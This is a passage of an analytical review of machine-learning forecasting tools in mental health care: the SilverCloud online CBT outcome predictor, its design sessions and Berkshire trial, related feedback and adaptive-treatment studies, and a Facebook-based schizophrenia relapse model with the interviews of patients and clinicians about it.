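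The neutral design has a drawback, because a flag is meant to get someone's attention and a grey box is easier to overlook than a red dial. The screen also keeps the kind of labels that many supporters had found vague, although the boxes and the hidden percentages should help. Thieme and colleagues accept that other designs may work better, especially for preventing over-trust and guiding supporters towards a next step. To prevent over-reliance, they also recommend training supporters before they use the tool and reminding them that forecasts can be wrong.

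### Should the tool recommend a next step?

One supporter was unhappy with the idea of a forecast without advice, saying that a 63% chance of improvement "doesn't tell me what I need to do". The team knew that more specific advice might be useful but left it out for several reasons.

Specific advice is hard to get right and wrong advice can do harm, which had also been reasons not to recommend modules. The team wanted a person to remain accountable for the decision and supporters to feel that their judgement still mattered. It also thought novices would learn less if software did the reasoning for them.

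Jacobs, He and colleagues (2021) reached a different conclusion in *Designing AI for Trust and Collaboration in Time-Constrained Medical Decisions*. They held 30-minute sessions with primary care clinicians who prescribe antidepressants, ten in the first round and eight in the second, with four in both. In the first round, they showed the clinicians a prototype that estimated how likely a patient was to stop treatment early. One clinician thought this was important but could not say what they would do differently if the risk was high. Others immediately suggested responses, such as asking a colleague to phone the patient after two weeks instead of waiting six weeks for an appointment.

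Jacobs and colleagues concluded that a tool should display these next steps because some clinicians would not think of them. When their second prototype showed a high risk, it also suggested increasing the dose more gently, seeing the patient sooner and arranging behavioural therapy. The clinicians found this useful and said it matched what they already did for patients they were concerned about.

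The clinicians were more doubtful about a second score, the estimated chance that a patient would stay on the same medicine for at least three months. Some could not think of a use for a high score. One said they might space out later appointments, and another worried that a "stable" patient might put up with side effects at home without getting in touch. Like the SilverCloud supporters, these clinicians saw that a reassuring prediction could lead to less care.

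The evidence for recommending a specific treatment is weaker. The second prototype also suggested antidepressants, and when a suggestion conflicted with what clinicians had learned, they were confused and often abandoned it. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) gave 220 clinicians descriptions of patients, some with a recommendation from a model. The recommendations did not make the clinicians' choice of antidepressant more accurate. *Integrating AI Recommendations into the Pharmacologic Management of Major Depressive Disorder* (Jacobs, Perlis and colleagues), an early analysis of this kind of experiment, found that clinicians' accuracy depended significantly on whether the recommendation was correct. This supports the SilverCloud team's concern about wrong advice.

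The two sides are closer than they seem. The next steps in the second prototype were ordinary clinic routines, which would suit many patients who were likely to stop treatment. The SilverCloud team mainly wanted to avoid telling supporters why a patient was not improving or which part of the program would help. It could have added a short list of options, such as phoning the patient or raising the case in supervision, without making any further predictions. Supporters had suggested these options, and a list would probably have helped novices most. A busy supporter might pick the first item without thinking, so the list would need testing too. Thieme and colleagues similarly suggest that a later design could encourage supporters to look for particular barriers.

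Both teams found that clinicians had no time to study an explanation of every prediction. The prescribers wanted to decide once whether to trust the tool, preferably based on randomised trials, and then use it. They asked for more detail only when a prediction surprised them.

### What patients have said

No patients took part in the 13 design sessions, and Thieme and colleagues recommend including them in future work. Jacobs and colleagues did not include patients either, although their clinicians asked for a tool they could look at with a patient. Neither project could therefore establish whether patients want their progress to be predicted, or whether they would want to see the prediction.

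Other design studies have asked people who had CBT what they want from an online service. *Design Considerations for the Integrated Delivery of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression* (Stawarz, 2020) describes research in Bristol with 18 people who had received CBT for depression. Twelve attended two-hour workshops and seven tested a prototype; one person did both. The researchers had them consider fictional patients so that nobody had to discuss their own history. In the prototype sessions, participants said what they were thinking while they completed tasks such as filling in a worksheet or messaging a therapist.

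Unlike SilverCloud's platform, this one combined online material with full therapy sessions, some by typed message. *Patients' and Therapists' Views of Integrated Online CBT for Depression* (Fox, Wiles and colleagues, 2024) reports on the trial that later tested it. Only four of the 18 people in the design study had used computerised CBT before. Most participants were women, and none came from a Black, Asian or other ethnic minority community.

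Workshop participants considered the relationship with the therapist the most important part of CBT. One wanted reassurance that somebody would read what she wrote and that it was "not just going to cyberspace". Participants were happy for software to confirm that they had finished a task, but they wanted the therapist to give feedback on the work itself.

They also wanted to see how far they had come, not how much work was left. One man preferred a page that asked what he wanted to get out of therapy to one that asked what he was struggling with, because he did not want to be reminded of his problems at every visit. Nobody asked these participants about forecasts, but their answers suggest that a patient might find the label "very unlikely" discouraging, even when shown in grey. The supporters' screen would need substantial changes before patients saw it.

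Participants and therapists saw benefits in therapists following what patients did between sessions, but also had concerns about being watched. One therapist said that "you haven't logged on for a week" might feel "a bit like Big Brother". SilverCloud's predictor collects no new data, but a patient who is comfortable with a supporter reading their scores may feel differently about software that uses them to predict failure.

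Research on other internet treatments also suggests that patients value personal contact. *Experiences of Individually Tailored Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2025) cites a systematic review by Patel and colleagues that identified personal support and personalised treatment as main themes in patients' accounts. The review also found that patients' initial attitudes affected how treatment went. If so, an early forecast of failure could discourage a patient who might otherwise have kept going.

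More recently, Lees (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence for Psychological Treatment Selection*, interviewed seven patients and 12 clinicians from TherapyMatch-D, a trial in which an algorithm helped to choose a therapy for people with depression rather than forecast their progress in online CBT. Some of the patients' clinicians had used the tool. Patients and clinicians said it could make the decision more collaborative and increase their confidence in it, but they still wanted people to remain central to the decision. Patients whose assessment included the tool had better expectations of therapy than those who had the usual assessment.

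Seven patients are too few to show that such a tool raises expectations in general. Hearing that a therapy suits them also gives patients a reason to be hopeful, unlike hearing in the third week that they are unlikely to improve. The Stockholm trial planned in *Study protocol for a triple-blind randomised controlled trial* will not show how patients react to bad news either, because its patients will not know whether their therapist is using a forecast about them.

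## Testing the online CBT predictor in a health service

After the design sessions, SilverCloud gave the tool to staff who were treating patients, first in a small American pilot and then in a randomised trial at the NHS Talking Therapies service in Berkshire.

### The pilot and the training

SilverCloud's *Exploring Machine Learning Tools to Improve Mental Health* describes the pilot, in which six supporters used the forecasts for eight weeks. Researchers interviewed each supporter every two weeks and held a focus group at the end. All six wanted to keep the tool, and they had high trust in its accuracy.

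But some forecasts confused them, especially forecasts of a poor outcome for patients who started with few symptoms. The company stopped showing forecasts for these patients. It also changed the label "Likely to improve" to "Likely to achieve reliable improvement" and put the latest questionnaire score next to the forecast. When there was no forecast, the screen now showed whether it was too early for one or the patient's starting score was too low.

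The company also revised the training, partly to prevent over-reliance. In Berkshire, every supporter with access to the tool attended a session on how the team had built the model, how accurate it was and how to interpret its labels. They worked through example cases with a good forecast, a bad forecast, an "unsure" forecast and no forecast, then practised using the tool and discussed possible problems with machine learning. The trainers told them not to share forecasts with patients, in case this influenced the treatment.

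Nobody tested whether the training worked. A direct test would give supporters some cases where the forecast was wrong and count how often they noticed.

### The Berkshire trial

Hisler and colleagues invited all 74 supporters in the service to take part, and 55 agreed. The researchers randomly assigned them to see the forecasts or to work as usual, and analysed the results of 51 (26 with the tool and 25 without). About 90% had already supported at least 40 patients on SilverCloud, so the trial provides little evidence about beginners.

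These supporters had about 2,390 patients during the trial, but most did not qualify for a forecast because they started with mild symptoms or completed fewer than three questionnaires. The results therefore cover 1,034 patients, 473 with the tool and 561 without. The researchers did not ask patients for consent because the trial counted as service evaluation and the researchers received only anonymous data. Since supporters were not supposed to mention the forecasts, most patients probably never knew about them.

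| Outcome | Difference when the supporter had the tool | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 score | Fell 0.03 points a week faster | No |
| GAD-7 score | Fell 0.02 points a week more slowly | No |
| Reliable improvement, PHQ-9 | Odds rose about 2% a week faster | No |
| Reliable improvement, GAD-7 | Odds rose about 1% a week faster | No |
| Time on the platform | 0.4 hours more | No |
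| Number of sessions | 1.5 more | No |
| Different tools used | 0.5 more | Yes (p = 0.02) |
| Pages visited | 11 more | Yes (p = 0.04) |
| Activities completed | 14 more | Yes (p = 0.03) |

The trial found no sign that the tool allowed "faster resolution of mental health problems", as SilverCloud had said it would when the trial began. Over eight weeks, the difference in PHQ-9 scores would add up to about a quarter of a point on a 27-point scale.

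The paper gives no confidence intervals, which would show how large a benefit the trial could have missed. It does say that the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between groups of 0.16 standard deviations (Cohen's d = 0.16), or slightly less than one point for the PHQ-9 scores in this trial. A large overall benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one remains possible.

The three differences in patients' activity were also small, at d = 0.14 each. The researchers tested five measures of activity, and none had a p-value below 0.01, which a common correction for five tests would require. More activity may also matter little for recovery, since activity counts had added almost nothing to the model's predictions.

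### The benefit for flagged patients

The claim of a clinical benefit rests on patients whose first forecast was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" on at least one questionnaire. The supporters of 293 such patients had the tool, and the supporters of another 355 did not. The researchers identified the 355 by running the model on the comparison group's scores without showing anyone the results. Patients with these forecasts were an estimated 5% more likely to improve reliably on the PHQ-9 if their supporter had the tool.

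The p-value for this result, 0.03, is weaker evidence than it seems. It comes from a test of whether the tool narrowed the gap between flagged and unflagged patients, which can also happen if unflagged patients do worse. Based on the paper's estimates, only about half of the narrowing seems to have come from flagged patients doing better with the tool. The rest seems to have come from unflagged patients doing slightly worse, although that difference was not statistically significant on its own.

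The researchers also tested whether the tool's effect differed for flagged patients on each of the nine outcomes in the table. If the tool did nothing and the nine tests were independent, there would be a 37% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. The outcomes overlap, so the real chance is somewhat lower, but still too high for one such result to be convincing. Flagged patients showed no matching benefit on the PHQ-9 or either GAD-7 measure.

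Patients also visited significantly more pages of the program when their supporter had the tool, but the increase came almost entirely from unflagged patients, who visited about 25 more pages. Flagged patients visited about three more, an increase that could easily be chance. Hisler and colleagues suggest that supporters used the forecasts to direct patients to useful parts of the program, but this pattern makes the benefit harder to explain.

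Hisler and colleagues say that the PHQ-9 result needs replication. The result is a good reason to run a trial designed around flagged patients, but not a strong enough reason for a service to buy the tool.

### What the company registered

ISRCTN's *A deep learning probability model to deliver feedback-informed, internet-delivered psychotherapy* (2021) is the trial's entry in a public registry, where researchers state in advance what they will measure. The registered primary outcome was symptoms on the PHQ-9 and GAD-7, and the main question was whether more patients would show reliable change. The paper reports these results, which showed no difference.

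The paper's two favourable findings about patients come from a separate analysis of flagged patients and a measure of patients' activity on the platform. The entry includes neither. The paper acknowledges that the analysis of flagged patients is exploratory, but it presents its hypothesis about activity as one of three main hypotheses.

The registered plan also included comparing the length and number of reviews that supporters gave to patients with different forecasts. The paper does not report this comparison, which would have been the best evidence of whether the forecasts changed what supporters did. The trial also fell short of its registered target of 96 supporters, which was more than the service had.

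All eight authors worked for SilverCloud or its parent company, Amwell, during the project, and six were still employees and shareholders when the paper came out. The registry lists SilverCloud as the trial's sponsor and funder, while the paper says the research received no specific grant. The authors reported the disappointing main result clearly, but they concluded that the tool was "useful and beneficial for therapists" based on what supporters said about it.

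It is unclear whether any service still uses the predictor. SilverCloud's *Supporting NHS Talking Therapies & Patients Every Step of the Way* still advertised the platform to NHS services in 2025 but did not mention the forecasts.

### How supporters used the forecasts

The trial did not record how often supporters looked at a forecast or acted on one. The only evidence of this comes from a survey after 12 weeks, in which supporters who had the tool rated statements on a scale where 3 was roughly neutral.

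They found the tool clear (4.3 on average) and fairly useful (3.7), and most wanted to keep it (3.85). They tended to disagree that it reduced how much they needed to find out about a patient (2.5), which is mildly reassuring about over-reliance. They were neutral on average about whether bad forecasts were demotivating (3.1), so the fear that many supporters had expressed in the design sessions was probably justified for some people but not for most. They disagreed more firmly that a bad forecast meant they could do nothing (2.2).

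About 59% of supporters also said they spent more time thinking about what to do in future sessions. 41% said they spent more time discussing cases with a supervisor or mentor, but only 7% said they did so with colleagues. These percentages come from fewer than 30 people, who had volunteered for the trial and may have wanted to be positive about their employer's new tool.

Supporters also said the forecasts were reassuring (4.0) and confirmed their own assessments (3.8). This may help explain why patients did no better overall. If supporters already knew who was struggling, the forecast gave them little reason to act differently.

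Even a supporter who learned something new had limited ways to respond, because most reviews were written messages of about 150 words. Hisler and colleagues suggest that phone calls might give supporters more chance to use the feedback.

### Does feedback help in other kinds of therapy?

Earlier research on feedback makes the Berkshire result less surprising. *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes* (de Jong, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the available meta-analyses, most of which covered ordinary therapy rather than online CBT. The largest combined 58 studies and found an average benefit of d = 0.15 for all patients and 0.17 for those who were not on track. That is about the smallest effect the Berkshire trial could reliably detect.

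Feedback appears to help more when therapists also get help responding to it. Some systems add "clinical support tools", such as an extra questionnaire about what is getting in the patient's way, or instructions and videos for the therapist. In meta-analyses of systems with these tools, the benefit for patients who were not on track was between 0.35 and 0.49. Few studies have directly compared features of feedback systems, so other differences between the trials may account for part of the tools' apparent advantage.

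De Jong and colleagues also cite recent studies in which warnings alone did not help. These studies suggest that a warning can demoralise therapists who are not told how to solve the problem, so the SilverCloud team's decision to leave out advice may have had drawbacks.

Much of this research is weak. Many trials were too small to detect the modest effects that feedback usually has, and therapists often did not use the feedback as intended. In most trials, as in the Berkshire trial, the questionnaire that generated the feedback was also used to measure success. Patients who know that their therapist is watching a score may answer differently, even if they feel no better.

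### Changing the treatment after a forecast

A trial in Stockholm went further by requiring therapists to change the treatment. In *Proof of Concept for an Adaptive Treatment Strategy to Prevent Failures*, Forsell, Jernelöv and colleagues (2019) studied 251 people in a nine-week online CBT program for insomnia. In the fourth week, a partly automated algorithm flagged 102 of them as likely to fail. The researchers randomly assigned half of these patients to adapted treatment and half to continue as before.

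The therapist phoned each patient in the adapted group for about 30 minutes to find out what was making the treatment difficult. The two could then agree on changes such as regular phone support, printed materials or more reminders. Therapists could not add treatment for other problems, such as worry, so patients received essentially the same therapy with more help to follow it.

The odds of treatment failure were about a third as high in the adapted group as among flagged patients who continued as before. A treatment counted as a failure if the patient's insomnia score neither fell by at least 8 points on a 28-point scale nor ended below 8. About half of the adapted group more than halved their symptoms, compared with about a quarter of the other flagged patients. However, the adapted group was not significantly more likely to be free of clinical insomnia at the end, and the researchers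 did not follow patients up after treatment.

Adapted treatment took therapists about 14 extra minutes per patient in each remaining week, not counting failed calls or posting materials. A SilverCloud supporter's whole review takes about as long. The SilverCloud model's cut-off flagged more than 60% of eligible patients in Berkshire, so a service using that cut-off would need the extra time for most of its caseload.

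The trial shows that extra help benefited flagged patients, but it cannot show that the forecast was necessary. The algorithm had flagged everyone in both groups, and the therapists knew this, so the groups differed only in treatment. Unflagged patients might have benefited just as much from a phone call.

A recent Finnish trial suggests that it matters whether phone support is targeted at patients at risk of dropping out. In *Scheduled telephone support in internet-delivered cognitive behavioral therapy for depression*, Pihlaja, Lipsanen and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 patients to online CBT with or without scheduled phone calls. The calls helped more patients finish the program but did not further improve their symptoms. In the team's earlier trial, with patients at risk of dropping out, similar calls had also improved symptoms. This is only a hint, because it comes from comparing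 two separate trials and the new one was small.

Another Swedish project, *Personalized Transdiagnostic Cognitive Behavior Therapy With Midtreatment Stepped Care*, adjusted university students' support according to early signs of progress. It was a feasibility study with no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the adjustment helped.

### The Swedish trial of required changes

The blinded trial described in *Study protocol for a triple-blind randomised controlled trial* combines a machine learning forecast with rules about what the therapist must do. It has 401 patients with depression, panic disorder or social anxiety. Half of them have therapists who see a colour for each patient:

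| Colour | Meaning | What the therapist does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Likely to succeed | Spends about 10 minutes a week on the patient instead of 15 |
| Yellow | Too uncertain to predict | Continues as usual |
| Light red | Likely to fail | Sends a questionnaire about obstacles and suggests limited changes |
| Dark red | Very likely to fail | Phones as soon as possible and agrees a new plan |

Therapists can overrule a colour rating. For example, if a patient rated dark red is motivated and doing all the exercises correctly, the therapist can consult a supervisor and leave the treatment unchanged, but must record the decision and keep monitoring the patient. Patients are told that the phone call is a routine check-up.

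The rule for green patients gives less of the therapist's time to patients with a good forecast, which was one of the worries raised in the SilverCloud design sessions. The researchers plan to check whether these patients do worse as a result. If they do not, therapists could use the time saved for some of the calls to everyone else.

ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Evaluating Clinical Routines for ICBT*, a copy of the trial's registry entry from early 2026, lists the trial as active but no longer recruiting and gives no results. The researchers chose the sample size by assuming a benefit of d = 0.50 for flagged patients, slightly less than in the insomnia trial. If the true benefit is closer to the 0.17 found in the largest meta-analysis, the trial will probably be too small to detect it. A clearly positive result would be the strongest evidence so far that forecasts can help patients in online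 CBT, but it would not separate the effect of the machine learning from that of the phone calls.

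## Predicting schizophrenia relapse from Facebook posts: the model and what patients said

A research group including psychiatrists at Northwell Health, a New York hospital system, and computer scientists at Georgia Tech has tried to predict psychotic relapse from Facebook posts. The online CBT forecasts use questionnaires that patients fill in as part of treatment, but people write Facebook posts for their friends, usually without thinking of their health records. The group published its model in 2019 and patients' views of it in 2024.

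### Building the model

For *Detecting relapse in youth with psychotic disorders* (2019), Birnbaum, Ernala and colleagues recruited 110 people aged 15 to 35 with a psychotic disorder, most of them from Northwell's early treatment clinic. At a single visit, each participant downloaded their Facebook history and gave it to the team. The team took the dates of hospital stays from medical records. It then excluded 59 people, mainly because they had never returned to hospital with a relapse (37) or the dates were missing (14). The remaining 51 had written 52,815 posts. Their average age was 24, and two-thirds had a diagnosis of schizophrenia.

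The team divided each person's posts into months, from their first hospital stay to their most recent one. They labeled the month before each relapse admission a relapse month and every other month healthy, even one that ended five weeks before an admission. This produced 49 relapse months and 719 healthy ones. Participants averaged 2.4 relapse admissions each, so more than half of the possible relapse months are missing, presumably because many people posted nothing in those weeks. If so, a model based on posts will miss people who stop posting before a relapse.

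The researchers calculated 607 measurements for each month and used 79 of them in the model. Some described language, such as the words and phrases a person used, how many words belonged to categories like "anger" or "health", and how readable and repetitive the posts were. Others described activity, including the number and timing of posts, new friends, likes, check-ins, and "co-tagging", or naming other people in a post.

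The team first compared a relapse month with a randomly chosen healthy month for each person. Swear words made up about 3.4 of every 1,000 words in relapse months and 1.7 in healthy months. Words about death also doubled, from 0.4 to 0.8, while words about health fell from about 9 to 2. In relapse months, people posted more at night, added more friends and tagged others more often.

Some of these changes fit what clinicians know about relapse, which often begins with irritability and broken sleep. The extra friending is harder to explain, because people usually withdraw as psychosis returns. Birnbaum and colleagues suggest it may reflect disorganised social behaviour. They also note that earlier research found more negative words and self-reference in people with depression, so these changes may be signs of being unwell in general rather than of returning psychosis. Some measurements would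 also differ by chance, because the study compared dozens of them.

Relapse months were rare, and one relapse can look quite different from the next, even in the same person. The team therefore trained the model only on healthy months, using a one-class support vector machine, an algorithm that learns from examples of a single kind. The algorithm treats each month as a point in a space with 79 dimensions, one for each measurement. It draws a boundary around the region that contains most of the healthy months and flags any new month outside it.

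The team trained the model on 90% of the healthy months, then tested it on the remaining 72 healthy months and all 49 relapse months. As Birnbaum and colleagues describe the training, healthy months from all 51 people went into one pool, so the boundary would measure what is unusual for the group, although they call the predictions personalised. Someone who always posts at 3 a.m. could then be flagged in an ordinary month. The team also seems to have held back months rather than people for testing, so the test does not show how well the model would work for a new patient.

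The researchers also tried longer healthy periods. A version trained on three-month periods correctly classified 90% of them as healthy but detected only 4% of relapse months. The one-month version detected 65%, and the team combined several such models to improve it further. The final version detected 71% of relapse months, but the share of healthy months it classified correctly fell from 47% to 38%.

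### How often a flag was right

The published percentages and the size of the test set are enough to reconstruct the results:

| | Relapse month | Healthy month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 35 | 45 | 80 |
| No flag | 14 | 27 | 41 |
| Total | 49 | 72 | 121 |

Of the model's 80 relapse flags, 35 (44%) were correct. Birnbaum and colleagues report a positive predictive value of 0.66, but they treat healthy months as the "positive" class, so that figure is the share of "healthy" predictions that were correct (27 of 41). Their table lists the 44% as the negative predictive value.

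The model flagged 71% of the relapse months, but it also flagged 62% of the healthy ones. Picking 80 of the 121 months at random would have caught about 32 relapses on average, only three fewer than the model. A standard significance test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.3, which is not good evidence that the model does better than chance.

Relapse months also made up 40% of the test set but only about 6% of all the months in the sample. At the sample's ratio of 719 healthy months to 49 relapse months, the model would flag about 449 healthy months and 35 relapse months, so only about 7% of its flags would be right. A clinician who already knew that 6% of months end in an admission would learn almost nothing from a flag. A patient who stayed well all year would get seven or eight of them. In an ordinary clinic, where some patients never relapse, an even smaller share of flags would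 be right.

Birnbaum and colleagues offer the serious counterargument that the model may have detected real episodes that never led to a hospital stay. Two of the researchers looked up the 45 wrongly flagged months in the patients' medical records and found information on 20. In 18 of the 20, a clinician had noted psychotic symptoms, and in six of those cases the patient was known to have stopped taking medication as prescribed. If all 18 flags counted as correct, the share of correct flags in the test would rise to 53 out of 80, or 66%.

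However, the team does not report a similar check of the 27 months that the model classified as healthy. Symptoms may have been just as common in those months, since many people with schizophrenia have some symptoms most of the time. Clinics are also more likely to have notes from months when the patient was unwell. The records are good evidence that admission is a poor marker of relapse, but they cannot show that the model distinguishes bad months from better ones.

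The test also does not show how much warning the model could give. Each relapse month ran up to the hospital admission, so the model used posts from the final days before admission. In real use, it would have to make a judgment before the month had ended.

### The accuracy statement that patients read

For *Patient Perspectives on AI-Driven Predictions of Schizophrenia Relapses* (2024), Yoo, Woo and colleagues interviewed 28 Americans with schizophrenia, aged 18 to 52, about this model. They recruited participants through support groups on Facebook and Reddit. Participants reported their own diagnoses, and none had contributed data to the model.

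Each interview began with the participant's experience of illness and relapse. The interviewer then showed them a short, plain-language description of the model. The description listed the kinds of data the model used and defined relapse as a worsening of symptoms that leads to hospitalization. According to the description, the algorithm was correct about two-thirds of the time when it classified someone as high risk.

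That last statement is wrong because the 0.66 from the 2019 paper applies to "healthy" results, not high-risk ones. Yoo and colleagues reversed the labels for the 71%, which they correctly present as the share of relapse months the model identified, but they did not reverse them for the 0.66. Birnbaum and De Choudhury co-wrote both papers, so reversed labels can evidently confuse even people who know the work well. To describe the model accurately, Yoo and colleagues would have had to tell patients that a high-risk result was right less than half the time in the test, and might be right about one time in 14 in everyday use.

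The mistake does not undermine most of the interviews, because people can fear surveillance whether or not the software is accurate. But when participants discussed how useful the warnings would be, or how many false alarms they could accept, they were thinking of a much better tool than the one the researchers had.

### What relapse means and who notices it

Participants defined relapse differently. Those who were usually free of symptoms tended to count any return of hallucinations or delusions. Others counted only a marked worsening, or losing touch with reality. One woman described managing voices and persecutory beliefs as part of daily life with schizophrenia. As long as she stayed in control of her actions, she said, "I don't see that as relapsing." Several people judged by what they stopped doing, such as washing, cleaning the house or doing the laundry.

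The model's definition of relapse depends on hospital admission, and none of these definitions matches it. The same warning could make one patient expect a few bad days and another expect to lose their job.

Participants found it easier to define a relapse than to notice one. They could recognise a hallucination as unreal when they were well, but during an episode they often lost this awareness, which clinicians call insight. They therefore relied on partners, relatives and friends to tell them. The woman who lived with voices would ask her husband whether he had heard a sound too, and often he had not. Another participant described asking people, "Have you noticed that I've been acting different?"

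Yoo and colleagues conclude that detecting a relapse is a social process, which designers of relapse predictors had overlooked. Someone who gets a private alert will probably still ask another person whether it is true.

Some participants thought an alert could make that conversation easier. One said it was sometimes "hard to get taken seriously", and that paranoia was so familiar they did not always think to mention it. A prediction would remind them to speak up and give them something to show.

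Relying on other people can also be difficult. One woman became wary of her husband when he did not accept her experiences as fact, and she saw that she had been unwell only after a change of medication. Another participant did not want to burden his girlfriend with managing his symptoms. He would also rather tell his therapist about an alert than his psychiatrist, whom he found stern and authoritarian. An app that automatically alerted a clinician or next of kin could easily contact the wrong person.

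Participants were fairly tolerant of false alarms, because they saw value in checking in with someone even if nothing was wrong. One thought relatives should hear about a warning whether or not it turned out to be right, as long as it did not frighten them. But she had read that two out of three warnings would be right. Relatives who received seven or eight false warnings a year might become frightened or stop paying attention.

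Many participants believed that their posts reflected their mental health. One recalled tweeting nonsense all night during an episode, and another said a stranger on Reddit had read his posts and asked if he was okay. They were less sure that software could tell illness from personality. One said, "A lot of people are just eccentric." This is a reasonable objection to a model that seems to compare each person with the whole group.

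### Surveillance, paranoia and being committed to hospital

Surveillance was the main ethical concern. Participants worried that Facebook would get the predictions, although a hospital and university team had developed the model independently of the company. Others mentioned hackers or platforms selling data to insurers. One man said, "if it alerts the police, that's pretty terrifying." A woman who had worked in criminal justice said her colleagues found information from defendants' accounts all the time.

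These are ordinary privacy concerns, and Yoo and colleagues do not dismiss them as symptoms. But psychosis adds a further risk, because people with psychosis commonly have the delusion that someone is watching them, and a relapse predictor does monitor what they write. The man who feared the police thought a pop-up could make him more paranoid even if the algorithm had correctly detected that he was already paranoid. If he is right, an accurate alert could worsen the episode it was meant to catch early, and measuring the model's accuracy would not detect that harm.

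One woman suggested that a therapist gently explain what the software does and why it is not harmful, though she knew this would not work for everyone. The explanation would probably work best while the person was well, since she also said the monitoring might scare her during a relapse.

Participants were also afraid of losing control over their treatment. The same man said he would be furious if the software automatically sent a result to his psychiatrist, because he would have no chance to explain the context and might end up in hospital. Another participant feared that her therapist might have her committed, though she said the therapist usually made sure she agreed with decisions. Participants wanted clinicians to treat a prediction as one more piece of information and to talk to them before acting on it.

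The interviews probably understate some of these fears. People who distrust researchers or avoid the internet because of paranoia are unlikely to answer an advertisement on Facebook. None of the 28 people interviewed identified as Black, while more than half of the 51 people whose posts went into the model were African American. Black patients might well have different views on police access or compulsory treatment.

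### Turning the interviews into a prototype

Yoo and colleagues used what they heard to design an app with three pages. One page explained the model, another showed the user's result with advice, and the third listed the Facebook posts the result was based on.

| What participants said | What the researchers put in the prototype |
|---|---|
| "Relapse" means different things to different people, and the word can be distressing | The result page avoids the word and tells a flagged user, "You may be experiencing some mental health issues" |
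| Family, friends and clinicians help them notice a relapse | The app asks whether the user wants to share the result with their "support system", with buttons for yes and no |
| They do not want software to dictate what they do | The app offers gentle suggestions about medication, sleep and hygiene |
| Hidden monitoring could feed paranoia | Users can read every post the model analysed and decide whether they agree with the result |

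The new wording is kinder, but it does not solve the problem of definitions. The model still flags months that resemble those before a hospital stay, and the message is now so general that it could apply to almost anyone. Users would have to guess how urgent the warning is.

The sharing question fits with what participants had said because it gives the user a reason to start a conversation and leaves the decision with them. The buttons did nothing in the prototype, but the researchers imagined that users would register chosen contacts in advance and the app would text or email those contacts.

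The list of posts directly addresses the fear of being watched in secret. It could also help a user spot a mistake, such as a song lyric that the model had treated as a sign of anger. But the list does not show which of the 79 measurements caused a flag, and seeing everything the software has read may not reassure someone who is already suspicious.

The prototype does much less to reduce the risks involving the police, Facebook or forced admission. Those depend mainly on who stores the data, what the law lets others demand, and what clinicians do with a result, none of which changes when a user chooses not to tell a relative.

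### Feedback from seven people

Seven of the 28 participants tried the prototype with their own Facebook data. The researchers left out the most recent three months to avoid alarming anyone with a prediction about the near future. They chose each person's most active month from the nine months before that, and deleted the data after the sessions.

None of the seven patients had a high-risk result, so their comments about warnings are guesses about how they would react, made while they were well and looking at reassuring results. The study doesn't show how a person with schizophrenia reacts when they read in an app that they may be getting ill.

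The seven clear results are also surprising. If the model flagged 62% of healthy months, as it did in the 2019 test, it would have about a one in a thousand chance of flagging none of seven healthy people. The prototype may have used a different cut-off, or these very active months may have been unusual. Yoo and colleagues do not discuss the difference, which makes the 2019 accuracy figures an uncertain guide to how the prototype would perform.

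All seven said they would share a worrying result with someone, but none would share a good one. One woman had promised her father she would tell him if she became ill again. Another, who was about to live away from her husband, had recently heard a voice and felt someone poke her when nobody was there. She thought the tool would be useful when she had no one at home to check with.

The patients disagreed about whether to share a warning that seemed wrong. Two would share a warning only if they agreed with it. Three would share any worrying result, because others might see a problem they had missed. This matters for the design because people often lose insight during a relapse, so those who share only the warnings they believe may not share one when they most need help. Yoo and colleagues accept that their features may not work during an active episode and describe the prototype as mainly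 for self-care in stable periods.

One possible answer is to let people decide while they are well whom the app should contact and when, much as the woman had done with her father. The study did not test this, and someone who agreed in advance could still feel betrayed when the app sent the message.

Participants also chose different kinds of supporters. Some named only relatives or partners, some only clinicians, and one mentioned peer support specialists he had met in a group. One woman expected her family to notice a change before the software did, because "they know you better than an AI model." She thought an alert could then confirm what they had seen.

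Some participants found it useful to reread their old posts on the page, which would not require any prediction. One man looked for errors in grammar and logic, since disorganised writing can be a symptom, and was pleased to find that his posts seemed happy. Another participant enjoyed remembering what he had been doing. A third recalled a notice from Facebook that other users had flagged her posts, which had helped her realise she was having a manic episode. She wanted the prototype to explain its warnings better than Facebook had.

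### The patients who donated data and the clinicians who might use it

The interviews and prototype gave patients a say in how an app might present a prediction, but the patients whose data the researchers used had much less influence. For *Missed Opportunities for Human-Centered AI Research*, Yoo, Woo and colleagues (2024) interviewed four AI researchers, four clinical researchers and eight people who had given data to THRIVE, the wider project that produced the Facebook model.

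The AI and clinical researchers had worked together on the research questions and on interpreting the results. The patients had met only the coordinators who recruited them and collected their data. One patient said of the researchers, "I'm just another name and a number to them." Most of the patients did not clearly understand the project's purpose, and some thought it was about how social media affects mental health. They had wanted to help other patients and were willing to trust the hospital with the details.

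Once the interviewers explained the possible uses, the patients had clear opinions. One wanted to hear about a prediction before anybody else did. Another did not want predictions sent to her doctors without her consent, because doctors already had authority over patients. A third saw a benefit, because her parents had not believed her when her first symptoms began, which delayed her treatment. The patients had consented to research, but no one on the project had asked them how the predictions should be used.

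Clinicians joined the design work earlier. *Designing a Clinician-Facing Tool for Using Insights From Patients' Social Media Activity* (Yoo, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2020) describes work with them on ways to show information from patients' accounts. For *Clinician Perspectives on Using Computational Mental Health Insights* (Yoo, Ernala and colleagues, 2021), researchers gave 15 clinicians a working prototype. It used Facebook data from patients with mood disorders, not psychosis, and placed graphs beside standard interview questions. For example, a question about sleep came with the number of posts written between midnight and 5 a.m.

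The clinicians liked the idea of looking at the graphs with a patient and asking what was happening at a particular time. One clinician also thought the graphs would be useful when patients miss appointments, since they are often ill at those times. But the clinicians shared the patients' concern that monitoring could feed paranoia, and they expected some people to censor their posts once they knew a clinician could see the results. A model trained on posts that people wrote freely might then stop working.

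One clinician said she would most want the data for patients whose own reports she did not trust, but that they were the least likely to give permission. She thought patients who agreed to share would probably answer her questions honestly anyway. Other clinicians worried about the extra work, and one asked whether a clinician who had access to a suicidal post but never saw it would be responsible for what followed.

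### Later work and access to posts

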